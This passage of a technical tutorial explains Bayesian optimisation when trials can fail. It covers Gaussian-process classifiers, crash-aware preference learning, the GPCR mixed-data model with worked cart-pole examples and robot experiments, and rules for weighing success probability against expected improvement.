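Two equally good settings give 0.5, and the probability rises as A's advantage grows.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) lets the person report a crash by pressing a button. The method, CrashPBO, then records that the crashed setting was worse than every setting that did not crash. It updates these comparisons after each trial, so twelve successes and three crashes produce 36 comparisons. It does not compare crashes with each other, and the first pair must include at least one success. The method needs no penalty value for crashes, because the comparisons record only which trial was worse, not by how much.

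Menn and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial functions with one to eight parameters, where about half of all settings crashed. Each search had ten trials per parameter. When each new trial was compared with the best one so far, crash reports reduced the share of crashed trials from 30% to 11%. The final result was also slightly better (0.87 against 0.85 on a normalised scale), but that difference is well within the variation between tests. The version without crash reports still compared crashed settings by their true values, so the reduction came from the extra comparisons that crash reports provided, rather than from hiding bad results from the other version.

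The reduction in crashes also depends on which trials the person compares. When they compared two new trials each time, the share of trials that crashed fell only from 18% to 12%, because the version without the button crashed less often to begin with. On the standard test functions, CrashPBO had slightly fewer crashes than SafeOpt. Menn and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's crashes on these functions to model settings they had to choose by rule of thumb.

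The hardware tests were smaller. In the first, three people each used 15 trials to tune a small quadcopter's backflip. Each had two or three crashes, and they ended up with a small flip, a round one and a fast one. The median trial took 75 seconds if it crashed and 25 if it succeeded. At those times, the fall in crash rate from 30% to 11% seen on the artificial functions would shorten the average trial from 40 seconds to about 31.

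The second test compared methods for making a pendulum on a rotating arm swing up and balance. In 20 trials per method, the swing-up failed 4 times with CrashPBO, 8 times without crash reports and 9 times with random search. With a small weight added, it failed 6, 8 and 12 times. The methods ranked in the same order both times, but each number comes from a single search. One starting setting failed in the CrashPBO run but worked in the run without crash reports, so chance may explain part of the difference.

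In the third test, a person steered a self-balancing one-wheeled robot through a figure of eight and over a ramp, with 20 trials for each task. The person reported four crashes in the first task, all for unstable motion, and three in the second, where the robot only turned too slowly. Menn and colleagues deliberately let people report a crash for any behaviour they strongly dislike. Logging unstable motion separately from other disliked behaviour would help an engineer see which settings endanger the robot.

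## Fitting a Gaussian-process classifier to successes and crashes

A Gaussian-process classifier estimates the probability that the next trial will succeed, which virtual data points can't do. This approach still fits the cost model to the successful trials only, and adds a second Gaussian process for the labels "success" and "crash". The drawback, as Stenger and colleagues note, is an extra model with extra parameters to set.

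### From a hidden function to a probability

The classifier assumes that every setting x has a hidden value h(x), which is high where trials tend to succeed and low where they tend to crash. Nobody can measure h. It has a Gaussian-process prior with a mean and a kernel, as the cost did, and a *link function* turns its value into a probability between 0 and 1. The probit link uses the cumulative normal distribution:

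P(success at x) = Φ(h(x))

A hidden value of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a value of 1.5 gives 0.93, and a value of −2 gives 0.02.

On the cart-pole, the hidden value is the distance between the average largest tilt and the limit, measured in standard deviations between runs. In the earlier example, with an average of 17°, a standard deviation of 2° and a limit of 20°, it is 1.5. The classifier has to infer this distance from the success and crash labels alone. The logistic link, 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), has a similar shape, and *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) used it in an early version of the method.

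Let yᵢ be +1 if trial i succeeded and −1 if it crashed, and let hᵢ be the hidden value at its setting. Because 1 − Φ(h) = Φ(−h), the probability of all n labels together is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | h) = Φ(y₁h₁) × Φ(y₂h₂) × … × Φ(yₙhₙ).

Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of h after the trials. Suppose that at an untried setting the posterior of h is normal, with mean m and variance v. Under the probit link, a trial succeeds when h plus a standard normal disturbance is above zero. That sum has mean m and variance 1 + v, so

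P(success) = Φ(m / √(1 + v)).

With m = 1 and v = 0.5, the probability is 0.79. If h were known to be 1, the probability would be 0.84, so uncertainty about h moves the prediction towards one half.

At points far from any trial, m and v return to their prior values. With v = 1, the success probability there is 0.50 for a prior mean of 0 and 0.24 for a prior mean of −1. A negative prior mean therefore makes the model more cautious in unexplored regions, which suits an engineer who expects most of the range to fail.

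### Why the fit needs an approximation

For measured costs with normal noise, the posterior is also normal, and the formulas for μ(x) and σ²(x) are exact. With success and crash labels, the posterior is no longer normal. A success is very unlikely when the hidden value is very low, but almost equally likely at values of 2 and 4. Multiplying the bell-shaped prior by the S-shaped curve Φ therefore shrinks one side of the bell and leaves a skewed distribution. With n labels, rescaling the result so that it integrates to 1 requires an n-dimensional integral that generally has no closed form.

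The usual solution is to approximate the skewed posterior with a normal distribution. The *Laplace approximation* centres the normal distribution on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. This is fast, but the approximation's mean differs from the posterior's because a skewed distribution's peak is not its mean.

*Expectation propagation* (EP) replaces each label with a made-up measurement of h that has its own noise variance:

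1. Start with made-up measurements so noisy that they contain no information.
2. Pick one trial and remove its made-up measurement from the fit.
3. Multiply the remaining normal distribution by the true factor Φ(yᵢhᵢ), and calculate the mean and variance of the result.
4. Choose the made-up measurement that produces the same mean and variance, and put it into the fit.
5. Go through all the trials repeatedly until the values stop changing.

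The ordinary regression formulas then give m and v if we replace the costs with the made-up measurements and τ² with each measurement's own variance.

*Variational inference* searches for the normal distribution q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior p, which is the average of log(q/p) under q. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising a lower bound on the probability of the labels. The divergence is large if q covers regions where p is almost zero, so the chosen distribution tends to be too narrow.

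After a single success, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the exact probability that a repeat of the trial succeeds is 2/3, or 0.667. The Laplace approximation gives 0.653 and EP gives 0.668. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared the two methods on predictions and on the estimated probability of the labels. They found EP better on both theoretical and experimental grounds, with results surprisingly close to those of a slow Monte Carlo calculation.

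A cruder option is to omit the link function and fit ordinary regression to the labels as if they were measurements. *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) does this for a model of blood flow in the lungs that returns an error for some parameter values. The paper cites speed, a closed-form posterior, and earlier experiments by Kuss in which label regression had a lower error rate than competing methods in high dimensions. But regression can predict values below 0 or above 1, so its output must be converted before it can be read as a probability.

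### One new crash on the cart-pole

Suppose the gains −9, −6 and −4 have worked under the 20° tilt limit, and the pole falls in the next run, at −2.5. The table shows the success probabilities before and after this crash. They come from EP with a probit link, a prior mean of 0 and a squared exponential kernel with s = 1 and a lengthscale of 3.

| Gain | Status | Before the crash | After the crash |
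|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | worked | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −6 | worked | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| −5 | untried | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| −4 | worked | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| −3 | untried | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| −2.5 | crashed | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| −2 | untried | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The crash lowers the probability most at and beyond the gain that failed and has no visible effect at −9, about two lengthscales away. In the final fit, EP turns the success at −4 into a measurement of 1.57 with variance 1.89, and the crash at −2.5 into a measurement of −1.41 with variance 1.66. Both variances are larger than the prior variance of h, so each label is weak evidence.

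This explains the surprising 0.50 at a gain where a run has just crashed. With s = 1, the hidden function varies across the range about as much as the outcome varies between runs. A single crash could therefore easily be bad luck, and the successes at −4 and −6 are evidence that it was. If the engineer knows that repeated runs at the same gain usually give the same outcome, s should be larger.

The labels also don't show that the run at −4 came much closer to the tilt limit than the run at −9. Marco and colleagues object to plain classifiers for this reason, and their own model also uses the measurements from successful trials.

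### When a crash always repeats

For a deterministic simulator, a success probability of 0.50 at a setting that has already crashed is simply wrong. Bachoc, Helbert and Picheny (2019), in *Gaussian process optimization with failures*, designed a classifier for this case. In their model, a trial succeeds exactly when h(x) is above zero. Each label gives the sign of h at one setting and nothing else. The calculation has three steps:

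1. Draw many sets of hidden values at the tried settings from the prior, and keep the sets whose signs match the labels. Specialised sampling methods do this more efficiently than simple rejection.
2. For each set, use ordinary Gaussian-process regression to find the mean m and variance v at the new setting. The probability that h is positive there is Φ(m/√v).
3. Average these probabilities over all the sets.

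The sampling is slow, but one batch of samples can be reused for every untried setting. Longer sampling makes the method more accurate because it doesn't approximate the posterior with a normal distribution. The scale s drops out of the model because multiplying h by a positive constant doesn't change its sign.

Bachoc and colleagues show that their model is the limit of an ordinary classifier as s grows. A small example makes the change visible. Keep only two cart-pole trials, the success at −4 and the crash at −2.5, with a prior mean of 0. The probability of success at a gain x then has an exact formula:

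P(x) = 1/2 + [arcsin ρ(x, −4) − arcsin ρ(x, −2.5)] / [π − 2 arcsin ρ(−4, −2.5)]

For the probit classifier, ρ(x, x′) is the kernel value k(x, x′) divided by 1 + s². For the sign-based model, ρ is the correlation between the hidden values at x and x′. The results below use a lengthscale of 3.

| Gain | Probit, s = 1 | Probit, s = 3 | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| −4 (worked) | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
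| −3.5 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| −3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| −2.5 (crashed) | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With s = 1, the two labels nearly cancel and the border between working and failing gains is hardly visible. The sign-based model places the border between the two trials. It also gives an untried gain of −2 almost no chance of working, because the squared exponential kernel produces very smooth functions, and one that falls from positive to negative usually keeps falling for some distance. A rougher Matérn kernel would extrapolate less confidently.

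Bachoc and colleagues tested the model on artificial functions of two parameters. They combined two lengthscales for the objective with two for the hidden function, and drew 20 pairs of functions for each combination. Each search had nine initial trials followed by 41 chosen ones. They compared the model with an ordinary EP classifier, and both searches multiplied expected improvement by the predicted probability of success. The search with the sign-based model approached the best result faster and had fewer crashes.

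Part of this advantage may come from the set-up. Increasing s makes the ordinary classifier sharper, and in three of the four combinations every search ended with s² at exactly 10. That looks like an upper limit in the software, which may have kept the ordinary classifier from becoming as sharp as the labels required.

The second test was the design of a car's cooling fan, with 15 parameters for the shape of the blades. For some shapes, the simulation doesn't converge and returns no efficiency. Both searches started from the same 75 designs, 18 of which had failed, and added 100 more. Both raised the best efficiency from 0.70 to 0.75, after 22 trials with the sign-based model and 25 with the ordinary classifier. The simulation crashed 23 times with the sign-based model and 34 times with the ordinary one. The test ran only one search with each classifier, so chance may account for some of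 the gap. Crashes were rare in the first 20 trials, when the searches stayed near good designs, and became more common after about 50, when they moved into uncertain regions.

The sign-based model is unsuitable for most hardware. If a gain works once and fails once, no hidden function can have both signs at that gain, so the labels have zero probability and the model can't be fitted. Even a single unlucky crash at a good setting fixes its success probability at zero for the rest of the search. Bachoc and colleagues leave random failures to future work. For a machine that repeats well but not perfectly, a probit classifier with a large s is safer.

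### Setting the parameters from a few labels

The lengthscale determines how large an area one crash rules out. Suppose the only trial so far is a crash, with a prior mean of 0 and s = 1. At a gain 1.5 away, the probit classifier gives a success probability of 0.35 if the lengthscale is 3, and 0.45 if it is 1. A lengthscale that is too long can exclude good settings near a crash, while one that is too short lets the search crash repeatedly along the same crash border. The classifier and the cost model should have separate lengthscales, because the cost can change slowly right up to a sharp border.

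As with the cost model, software can choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This goes wrong when all the labels are the same. For the three successful cart-pole trials, with a prior mean of 0 and s = 1, the probability of the labels is 0.125 with a very short lengthscale, 0.19 with a lengthscale of 3, and 0.25 with a very long one. If the software can also change the prior mean, it can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 by raising the mean. The fitted classifier then predicts success everywhere, including at gains of −2.5 and −2. If every trial has crashed, it predicts crashes everywhere.

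A milder form of the error remains after crashes have appeared. In the artificial tests by Bachoc and colleagues, the true mean of the hidden function was 0, so half of all settings should fail. At the end of the searches, the average estimate of this mean was between 0.41 and 0.64 for each of the four combinations. In regions far from any trial, these estimates give success probabilities between 0.66 and 0.74 instead of 0.50. They attribute the error to the small number of trials in crash regions. A search that avoids crashes therefore tends to make its feasibility model overestimate the probability of success in regions it has not visited.

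The lengthscale was also hard to estimate. Where the true value was 0.1, the final estimates averaged 0.37 and 0.24. The corresponding estimates for the objective, which were based on measured values, averaged 0.10 and 0.32 against true values of 0.1 and 0.3.

An engineer can limit these errors by fixing the prior mean instead of fitting it, at least until the data contain several labels of each kind. A prior on the lengthscale helps for the same reason as in the cost model. Spreading out the initial trials also helps, if some failures are tolerable, because it samples regions where trials fail as well as regions where they succeed.

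### Wrong labels and several causes of failure

An operator may press the emergency stop by mistake, or a bump may knock the pole over at a gain that normally works. Under the probit link, a crash where h = 3 has a probability of only about 0.001, so the model has to lower h sharply to explain it. A common modification allows for a small rate ε of wrong labels:

P(label "success") = ε + (1 − 2ε) Φ(h)

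With ε = 0.02, the same crash has a probability of about 0.02, so the model can treat it as an error without changing h much. If ε is too high, the model will also treat genuine crashes as errors when they appear alone among successes.

Trials can also fail for different reasons. On the cart-pole, a weak gain may let the pole fall, while a very strong one may overload the motor. A single classifier for both failures needs a hidden function that rises and then falls across the range of gains, which may force a short lengthscale. Separate classifiers allow each hidden function to only rise or only fall, so a longer lengthscale works. If the two causes are independent and each classifier gives a success probability of 0.9, the probability that the trial succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

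Separate classifiers need more data, however, because each one has only the crashes from its own cause. A run that ends when the pole falls also doesn't show whether the motor would have overloaded later, so the engineer can't safely count it as a success for the overload classifier and has to omit it. With only a few crashes, one classifier for all causes is usually more practical.

Sometimes the engineer can't separate the causes of failure. *Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds* (Iwazaki, Takeno and colleagues) considers failure regions formed by an unknown number of hidden constraints. Its method assumes only that the best setting lies inside the working region and not on its border. This assumption is mild in many problems, but it rules out a machine that performs best at the edge of failure.

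### Checking the probabilities

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the trials it gives a 0.8 probability of success succeed. The simplest check is to record the predicted probability before each trial, then compare the sum of these probabilities with the number of successes. Twenty trials with a prediction of 0.8 should produce about four crashes, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Nine crashes would be strong evidence that the model is too optimistic, but six could easily be chance.

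Each prediction has to come from the model as it was before that trial, because the model adapts to a label once it is in the data. The sign-based model then reproduces every label perfectly. If the engineer has saved only the final data, a reasonable substitute is to leave out one trial at a time and predict its label from the others.

Counting crashes can hide errors that cancel, such as too much confidence in one region and too little in another. A logarithmic score detects these errors better. It gives each trial a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. The penalty for a crash is 1.6 if the predicted chance of success was 0.8, and 4.6 if it was 0.99. Always predicting 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 per trial, so a classifier with a higher average penalty does worse than that.

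The search affects this check because it tends to choose settings where the model predicts both a good objective value and a high chance of success, and some of those chances are overestimated. The crash rate among the chosen trials can therefore exceed the predicted rate even if the model is well calibrated over the whole range of settings. The chosen trials are the ones that matter for avoiding failures. If they crash too often, lowering the prior mean or shortening the lengthscale makes the model more cautious about settings far from known successes.

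### Other kinds of classifier

A feasibility model can also be a support vector machine, which finds the border between successes and crashes that keeps the largest distance from the nearest trials on either side. It predicts which side a new setting is on, and a second fit has to turn the distance from the border into a probability. *A Classification Approach to Efficient Global Optimization in Presence of Non-Computable Domains* uses this type of classifier to keep a design search from stopping when the next design can't be simulated.

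A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each setting the label of the closest trial. After the four cart-pole trials, it predicts success for every gain below −3.25 and failure for every gain above it, with the same confidence at −4, which worked, as at −7.5, which nobody has tried. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each of which divides the range of settings into blocks. The forest's prediction stays constant beyond the outermost trials.

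The Gaussian process differs from the other classifiers mainly in that its prediction returns to the prior mean where there are no data. This matters most in the first few dozen trials, when much of the range is untested. With thousands of simulations, the other classifiers are attractive because they are quick to fit.

### Uses in design and simulation

Wauters, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing DAIMYO*, optimise the design of a *tail-sitter*, a drone that takes off upright and then tilts by 90° to fly like an aeroplane. They search over 12 variables that describe the wing and the control surfaces. For each design, the software plans take-off, cruise, turning and landing, tunes a controller, and then runs a more accurate flight simulation repeatedly. A design counts as failed if the software finds no feasible flight path or if the repeated simulations don't yield a usable estimate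 of how much the performance varies.

An EP classifier learns from these labels. The search starts with 127 designs and can add up to 200 more. In simulated flights, the resulting designs used less energy than the starting design, with less variation between flights. When Wauters and colleagues ran the design process without the accurate simulation, the controller tuning found no gains with which the resulting drone could fly. Both of their comparisons kept the classifier, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

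DAIMYO's definition of failure also mixes two causes. A drone may be unable to fly the manoeuvre, or the path planner may get stuck on a drone that could. The classifier learns to avoid both kinds of design, which saves computing time but may exclude a good drone because the planner got stuck. Rerunning a few failed designs from a different starting path would show how often the planner caused the failure.

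Fluid simulations and machine-learning software fail in similar ways. *pBO-2GP-3B*, by Tran, Sun and colleagues, combines feasibility classification with a search that runs several fluid-dynamics simulations at once. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max Value Entropy Search* (2019) deals with tuning machine-learning models, where a training run can run out of memory. It uses separate Gaussian processes for the objective and the constraint. A nearly deterministic classifier suits memory errors, because a model too large for the memory will normally fail every time.

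The case for a classifier is weaker in laboratory science. Adding one to floor padding brought no benefit in the materials-growth tests described earlier, which used artificial functions. But those tests measured progress towards the best material, and a laboratory may accept a slower search with fewer failures if each failed growth wastes a day or contaminates a chamber.

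## Learning the failure threshold from measurements of successful trials

A classifier learns only from success or failure labels, so it doesn't use information about how close each successful trial came to failing. Ordinary regression on a measured margin, such as the largest tilt in each cart-pole run, uses this information but has to leave out the crashes.

Leaving a crash out of the regression makes its predictions misleading. With the settings given with the table below, regression on the three working gains predicts a largest tilt of 15.4° at a gain of −2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.9°. For a limit of 20°, this gives a success probability of 0.95, even though the pole has just fallen at that gain.

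Earlier methods usually required constraint data of one kind, either measured values or success/failure labels. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) models each constraint with a hidden function and fits it differently depending on which kind of data the trials produce. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max Value Entropy Search* treats constraints that return a noisy value and constraints that return only a label as two separate scenarios. The cart-pole fits neither scenario, because the kind of data it returns depends on how the trial ended.

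### A crash as an unknown value above the threshold

Marco and colleagues designed a model for such mixed data and named it GPCR, short for "Gaussian process for classified regression". It describes the constraint g with a single Gaussian process and uses a likelihood with two parts:

p(y, success | g) = N(y; g, τ²) if g ≤ c, and 0 if g > c

p(crash | g) = 1 if g > c, and 0 if g ≤ c

Here y is the measured value of the constraint, N(y; g, τ²) is a normal density with mean g and variance τ², and c is the threshold. The model treats a successful trial almost as ordinary regression would, except that it also rules out values of g above c. A crash rules out values below c and fits all values above c equally well. The user doesn't have to choose a penalty for crashes, because the kernel and nearby measurements determine which values above c are plausible.

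The sharp cut at c means that the posterior is not normal, so GPCR approximates it by expectation propagation. This gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every untried setting, and the probability of success is

P(success at x) = Φ((c − μ(x)) / σ(x)).

In the robot experiment described below, g was an electric current and the learned threshold was 112.34 A. Suppose, for illustration, that the model predicts μ = 108 A and σ = 4 A at some setting. The probability of success is then Φ(4.34/4) ≈ 0.86. With σ = 10 A it would be 0.67.

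The next table shows GPCR applied to the cart-pole, with the 20° limit known. The tilts at −9, −6 and −4 were 4°, 9° and 14°, and the run at −2.5 crashed. The prior has a mean of 12° and a standard deviation of 8°, the measurement noise is 1° and the lengthscale is 3. The last column repeats the classifier's probabilities from the previous section.

| Gain | Status | Regression without the crash | GPCR | Classifier |
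|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | worked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| −4 | worked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| −3 | untried | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| −2.5 | crashed | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| −2 | untried | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The crash raises the predicted tilt at −2.5 from 15.4° to 21.2° and also raises the prediction at −2. The gains that worked keep a success probability near 1 because their measured tilts are far below the limit. The remaining success probability of 0.13 at −2.5 is an approximation error, because the crash rules out every tilt below 20° there but a normal distribution always has some probability on both sides of the limit.

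GPCR is more decisive than the classifier partly because, like the sign-based model for deterministic simulators, it assumes that the same setting always gives the same outcome. It therefore has the same difficulty with contradictory labels, and even a success and a crash at neighbouring settings can make the calculation unstable. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the model that deals with this by assuming more noise in the successful measurement.

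For the same reason, σ(x) covers the uncertainty about g but not the variation between runs. After many trials near a setting, σ(x) becomes small and the predicted probability approaches 1, even if an unlucky run could still cross the threshold. If the variation comes from the machine rather than the sensor, replacing σ(x) with √(σ(x)² + τ²) gives a more realistic probability for the next run.

### Estimating the threshold

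If nobody knows c, GPCR fits it together with the parameters θ of the kernel. Marco and colleagues choose the values that maximise

log Z(c, θ) + log p(c) + log p(θ), subject to c > y_max.

Z(c, θ) is the approximate probability of all the observed data, p(c) and p(θ) are priors, and y_max is the largest value measured in any successful trial. The condition follows from the definition of a threshold, since the limit can't be 100 A if a jump at 104 A succeeded. The gap between c and y_max has a Gamma prior, which allows only positive numbers.

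Without a prior, the estimated threshold can diverge to infinity if every trial has succeeded, or to minus infinity if every trial has crashed, just as a classifier's prior mean can.

Even data that include both successes and failures determine the threshold only loosely. Suppose the true limit in the cart-pole example is 20°, but the engineer doesn't know it. With the kernel parameters fixed as before, the four trials are most probable under a threshold of about 15° and only about one eighth as probable under a threshold of 20°. The three measured tilts lead the model to expect about 15° at −2.5, so a low threshold most easily explains the crash there. The trials establish only that the limit is above 14°.

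The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior until some trials succeed near the true limit. To set the prior, an engineer has to decide how far, in amperes or degrees, the limit might plausibly lie above the highest value measured in a successful trial. Marco and colleagues found that their average estimates in artificial tests ended slightly above the true threshold, which they attribute to the prior.

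An estimate that is too high leads to crashes, which lower it. One that is too low may last longer, because the search then avoids the settings whose success would raise it. A faulty sensor can also keep the estimate too high, since one false reading of 150 A in a successful trial forces the threshold above 150 A for the rest of the search. Any success with an unusually high reading is therefore worth repeating.

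### The jumping robot

Marco and colleagues tested the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot with eight motors. A planner calculates the motor torques for a high jump from an approximate model of the robot, and a feedback controller corrects the errors. The search tuned four of the controller's gains, which are the same for all legs. Two set how strongly the knees and hips react to a position error at the start of the jump, and the other two set how strongly they damp the motion.

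Higher jumps need more current, and the motors shut down when drawing too much current makes the supply voltage drop. The constraint was on the sum of the peak currents measured in the eight motors. Only successful jumps returned values for this sum and the jump height.

The search ran for 50 trials, ten of which failed, all in a region where the position gains were high. Most jumps between trials 12 and 34 were high, but some of these trials failed. The search then moved to safer settings, where the jumps were generally lower. The best setting, from trial 26, was close to settings that failed. Over ten repeats, it averaged a jump height of 0.784 m and a current of 104.48 A, with variations of about 2 mm and 1.3 A. The final estimate of the failure threshold was 112.34 A.

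The best jump others had achieved on this robot, after considerable manual tuning, was 0.65 m. Marco and colleagues report a 34% improvement. That figure fits an increase from 0.40 m to 0.534 m in height above the robot's resting position, which is 0.25 m off the ground. Measured from the ground, the improvement is about 21%.

The experiment shows that a search using mixed data on a real machine can find a better setting than people had found by hand. It doesn't show how much GPCR contributed, because Marco and colleagues ran no other optimiser on the robot. A search with floor padding might also have found a high jump in 50 trials. Marco and colleagues also tested the model's final recommendation, the setting with the highest predicted jump among those with a success probability of at least 0.9. The robot jumped slightly lower with this setting than with the one from trial 26.

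The estimate of 112.34 A is also hard to verify, since nobody knew the true limit. Marco and colleagues suggest storing it for later safety mechanisms. The highest current from a successful jump would be a more cautious choice, because the estimate always lies above it.

### Choosing what to measure

GPCR works only if a sensor measures the quantity that causes failure and successful trials return that measurement. Suppose Solo had sometimes slipped on landing after a jump that drew little current. To account for the crash, the model would have to predict a very high current at that setting, right next to settings with low measured currents. Only a function with a sharp peak can fit both, so the fitted lengthscale would probably become short, as it does with a large fixed penalty. If the engineer can recognise such failures, a separate classifier should learn from them instead.

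The threshold is also less precise when the measured quantity is only correlated with the cause of failure. Solo's motors may reach their peak currents at different moments, so the sum of the peaks can exceed the highest total current the robot draws at any moment. Two jumps with the same sum can therefore load the power supply differently. The lowest supply voltage during the jump would probably have been a more direct measure of how close the robot came to shutting down.

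As with separate classifiers, several measured causes need one model each, and the engineer has to know which limit each failed trial broke.

Stenger and Abel describe GPCR as the non-heuristic alternative to penalties and classifiers. Its main practical drawback is that it needs an extra model, as a classifier does. Stenger and colleagues add that using GPCR in a search with no other constraints also requires changing the acquisition function.

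### Applying the model to the cost

The 2019 version of GPCR avoids this drawback when it models the cost itself, with c as the highest cost that a working controller can have. A crash then counts as an unknown cost above c, and the ordinary loop avoids the region because the predicted cost there is high. In the cart-pole example, the worst successful run had a cost of 3.1, so the model would place the cost of the fall above roughly 3.1, whereas floor padding would set it to exactly 3.1.

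Marco and colleagues developed the idea after a problem with Apollo, a humanoid robot that balances a pole. In an earlier search, one controller kept the pole up, but so poorly that its cost exceeded the fixed penalty for failures. They had to raise the penalty and start again. GPCR adjusts the threshold during the search, and the earlier trials remain usable.

They then ran three searches on Apollo. A trial failed if the robot's hand moved more than 13 cm from its starting position or accelerated faster than 3 m/s². The last column gives the average cost over five repeats of the setting the model recommended.

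| Parameters tuned | Treatment of the two limits | Trials | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both as crash labels in the cost model | 30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Hand movement measured, acceleration as a label | 30 | 0.41 |
| 5 | Both as crash labels in the cost model | 80 | 0.34 |

The second search is the best check of threshold estimation on hardware, because Marco and colleagues knew the limit was 13 cm but withheld it from the model. The model's final estimate was 12.75 cm. Measuring the hand movement may also explain why the second search reached a lower cost than the first, but each result comes from a single run with a random start. The recommended settings also differed between the two searches, which Marco and colleagues take as a sign that 30 trials were too few.

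The model can do little without successful trials. In the five-parameter search, the first 51 trials all failed, as did 65 of the 80 overall. With no measured costs, the model had only labels to learn from, and Marco and colleagues had to set the threshold to zero by hand to keep the calculation stable.

The first success, at trial 52, had a cost of 0.569 and moved the estimated threshold to 0.602. At trial 69, a controller that barely balanced the pole had a cost of 51.64, and the estimate jumped to 51.52. This avoided a restart, but every crash now counted as a cost above 51.52, while good controllers had costs below 1. The model therefore had to fit the same kind of abrupt jump in cost that a large fixed penalty creates.

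The new estimate was also slightly lower than a cost that a working controller had just produced. This was possible because the 2019 version used a wide normal prior for c. The later version uses a Gamma prior, which rules it out.

### Hybrid models with a known threshold

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues combined labels and measurements before GPCR did, in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015). According to Marco and colleagues, they used measured values close to the border between safe and unsafe settings and labels further away. GPCR can use a measurement from any successful trial, however far from the border.

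*Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Partial Observations* (Wang and Li, 2023) uses nearly the same likelihood as GPCR but fixes the threshold at zero. This suits problems where the engineer knows the limit, such as the largest size allowed for a machine-learning model. To save time, Wang and Li fit the kernel parameters by ordinary regression to the real measurements and the artificial ones from expectation propagation, instead of maximising the approximate probability of the original data.

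They first compared the hybrid model with a classifier on 36 evenly spaced settings, half of which returned no constraint value. The classifier split the working region into three parts. The hybrid model correctly predicted one connected region and covered most of it.

A more accurate border didn't lead to fewer failures in Wang and Li's optimisation tests. Each search began with 11 trials per parameter and added 100 more, and they repeated it 20 times. The table shows the median best result and the average share of trials that succeeded for the two feasibility models, in searches that multiply expected improvement by the probability of success.

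| Problem | Better result is | Best result, classifier | Best result, hybrid | Successes, classifier | Successes, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley function, 10 parameters | lower | 0.70 | 0.66 | 77.9% | 38.4% |
| Pressure vessel, 4 parameters | lower | 8,155 | 7,598 | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Neural network, 8 parameters | higher | 0.978 | 0.981 | 84.5% | 64.8% |
| Simulated swimmer, 16 parameters | higher | 322 | 245 | 82.3% | 67.2% |

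The hybrid model gave a better result on three problems and a clearly worse one on the swimmer, and it led to more failures on all four. Wang and Li note that it does not always improve existing search methods.

One plausible reason for the extra failures is that the hybrid model can follow a measured trend towards the border, where the best settings often lie but trials fail more often. A classifier trained on labels alone tends to keep the search closer to known successes. The extra failures may be acceptable when each one does little harm. An engineer who wants fewer failures can use the measured margins to stay further from the threshold, for example by requiring a high success probability before running a trial.

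## Choosing the next trial under a risk of failure

A feasibility model gives the probability p(x) that a trial at setting x succeeds, and the model of the objective gives the trial's expected improvement EI(x). How the search combines these two numbers to choose the next trial largely determines how often trials fail.

The most common rule multiplies them and runs the trial with the highest value of

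p(x) × EI(x).

A minimum-probability rule selects the setting with the highest expected improvement, EI(x), among those whose estimated probability of success, p(x), is at least a chosen value α.

Suppose setting A has an expected improvement of 0.30 and a success probability of 0.2, while setting B has an expected improvement of 0.10 and a success probability of 0.9.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Next trial |
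|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement alone | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| Weighted by p | 0.06 | 0.09 | B |
| Minimum of 0.5 | rejected | 0.10 | B |
| Minimum of 0.95 | rejected | rejected | none |

The weighted rule always proposes a trial, but that trial can carry any risk of failure if the possible gain is large enough. If A had an expected improvement of 0.50, its score would rise to 0.10, and the search would run a trial with an 80% chance of failing.

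A minimum-probability rule never does that, but it may leave nothing to try. In the earlier cart-pole example, after one crash, the classifier gave success probabilities of at most 0.74 even to the gains that had worked, so a minimum of 0.9 would exclude them all. GPCR, which also used the measured tilts, gave the working gains probabilities close to 1. So a high minimum is practical only with a feasibility model that can assign high success probabilities after a few trials. If no setting qualifies, the engineer can lower α for one trial or repeat the setting with the highest p, which reduces the model's uncertainty around that setting.

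If the predicted probabilities are correct, α also limits the average number of failures. With α = 0.95, 50 trials produce at most 2.5 failures on average. If every trial has a success probability of exactly 0.95 and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 92%. Getting that chance below 10% would take an α of about 0.998.

### Why the two numbers are multiplied

Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, derive the weighted rule by counting an improvement only if the trial succeeds. Let S(x) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let η be the cost of the best successful trial so far. The improvement is then

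S(x) × max(η − f(x), 0).

If the outcome and the objective value are independent under the model, the average of this product is the product of the averages, p(x) × EI(x). With several independent constraints, p(x) is the product of their individual probabilities. If the constraints depend on each other, their joint probability must be computed numerically.

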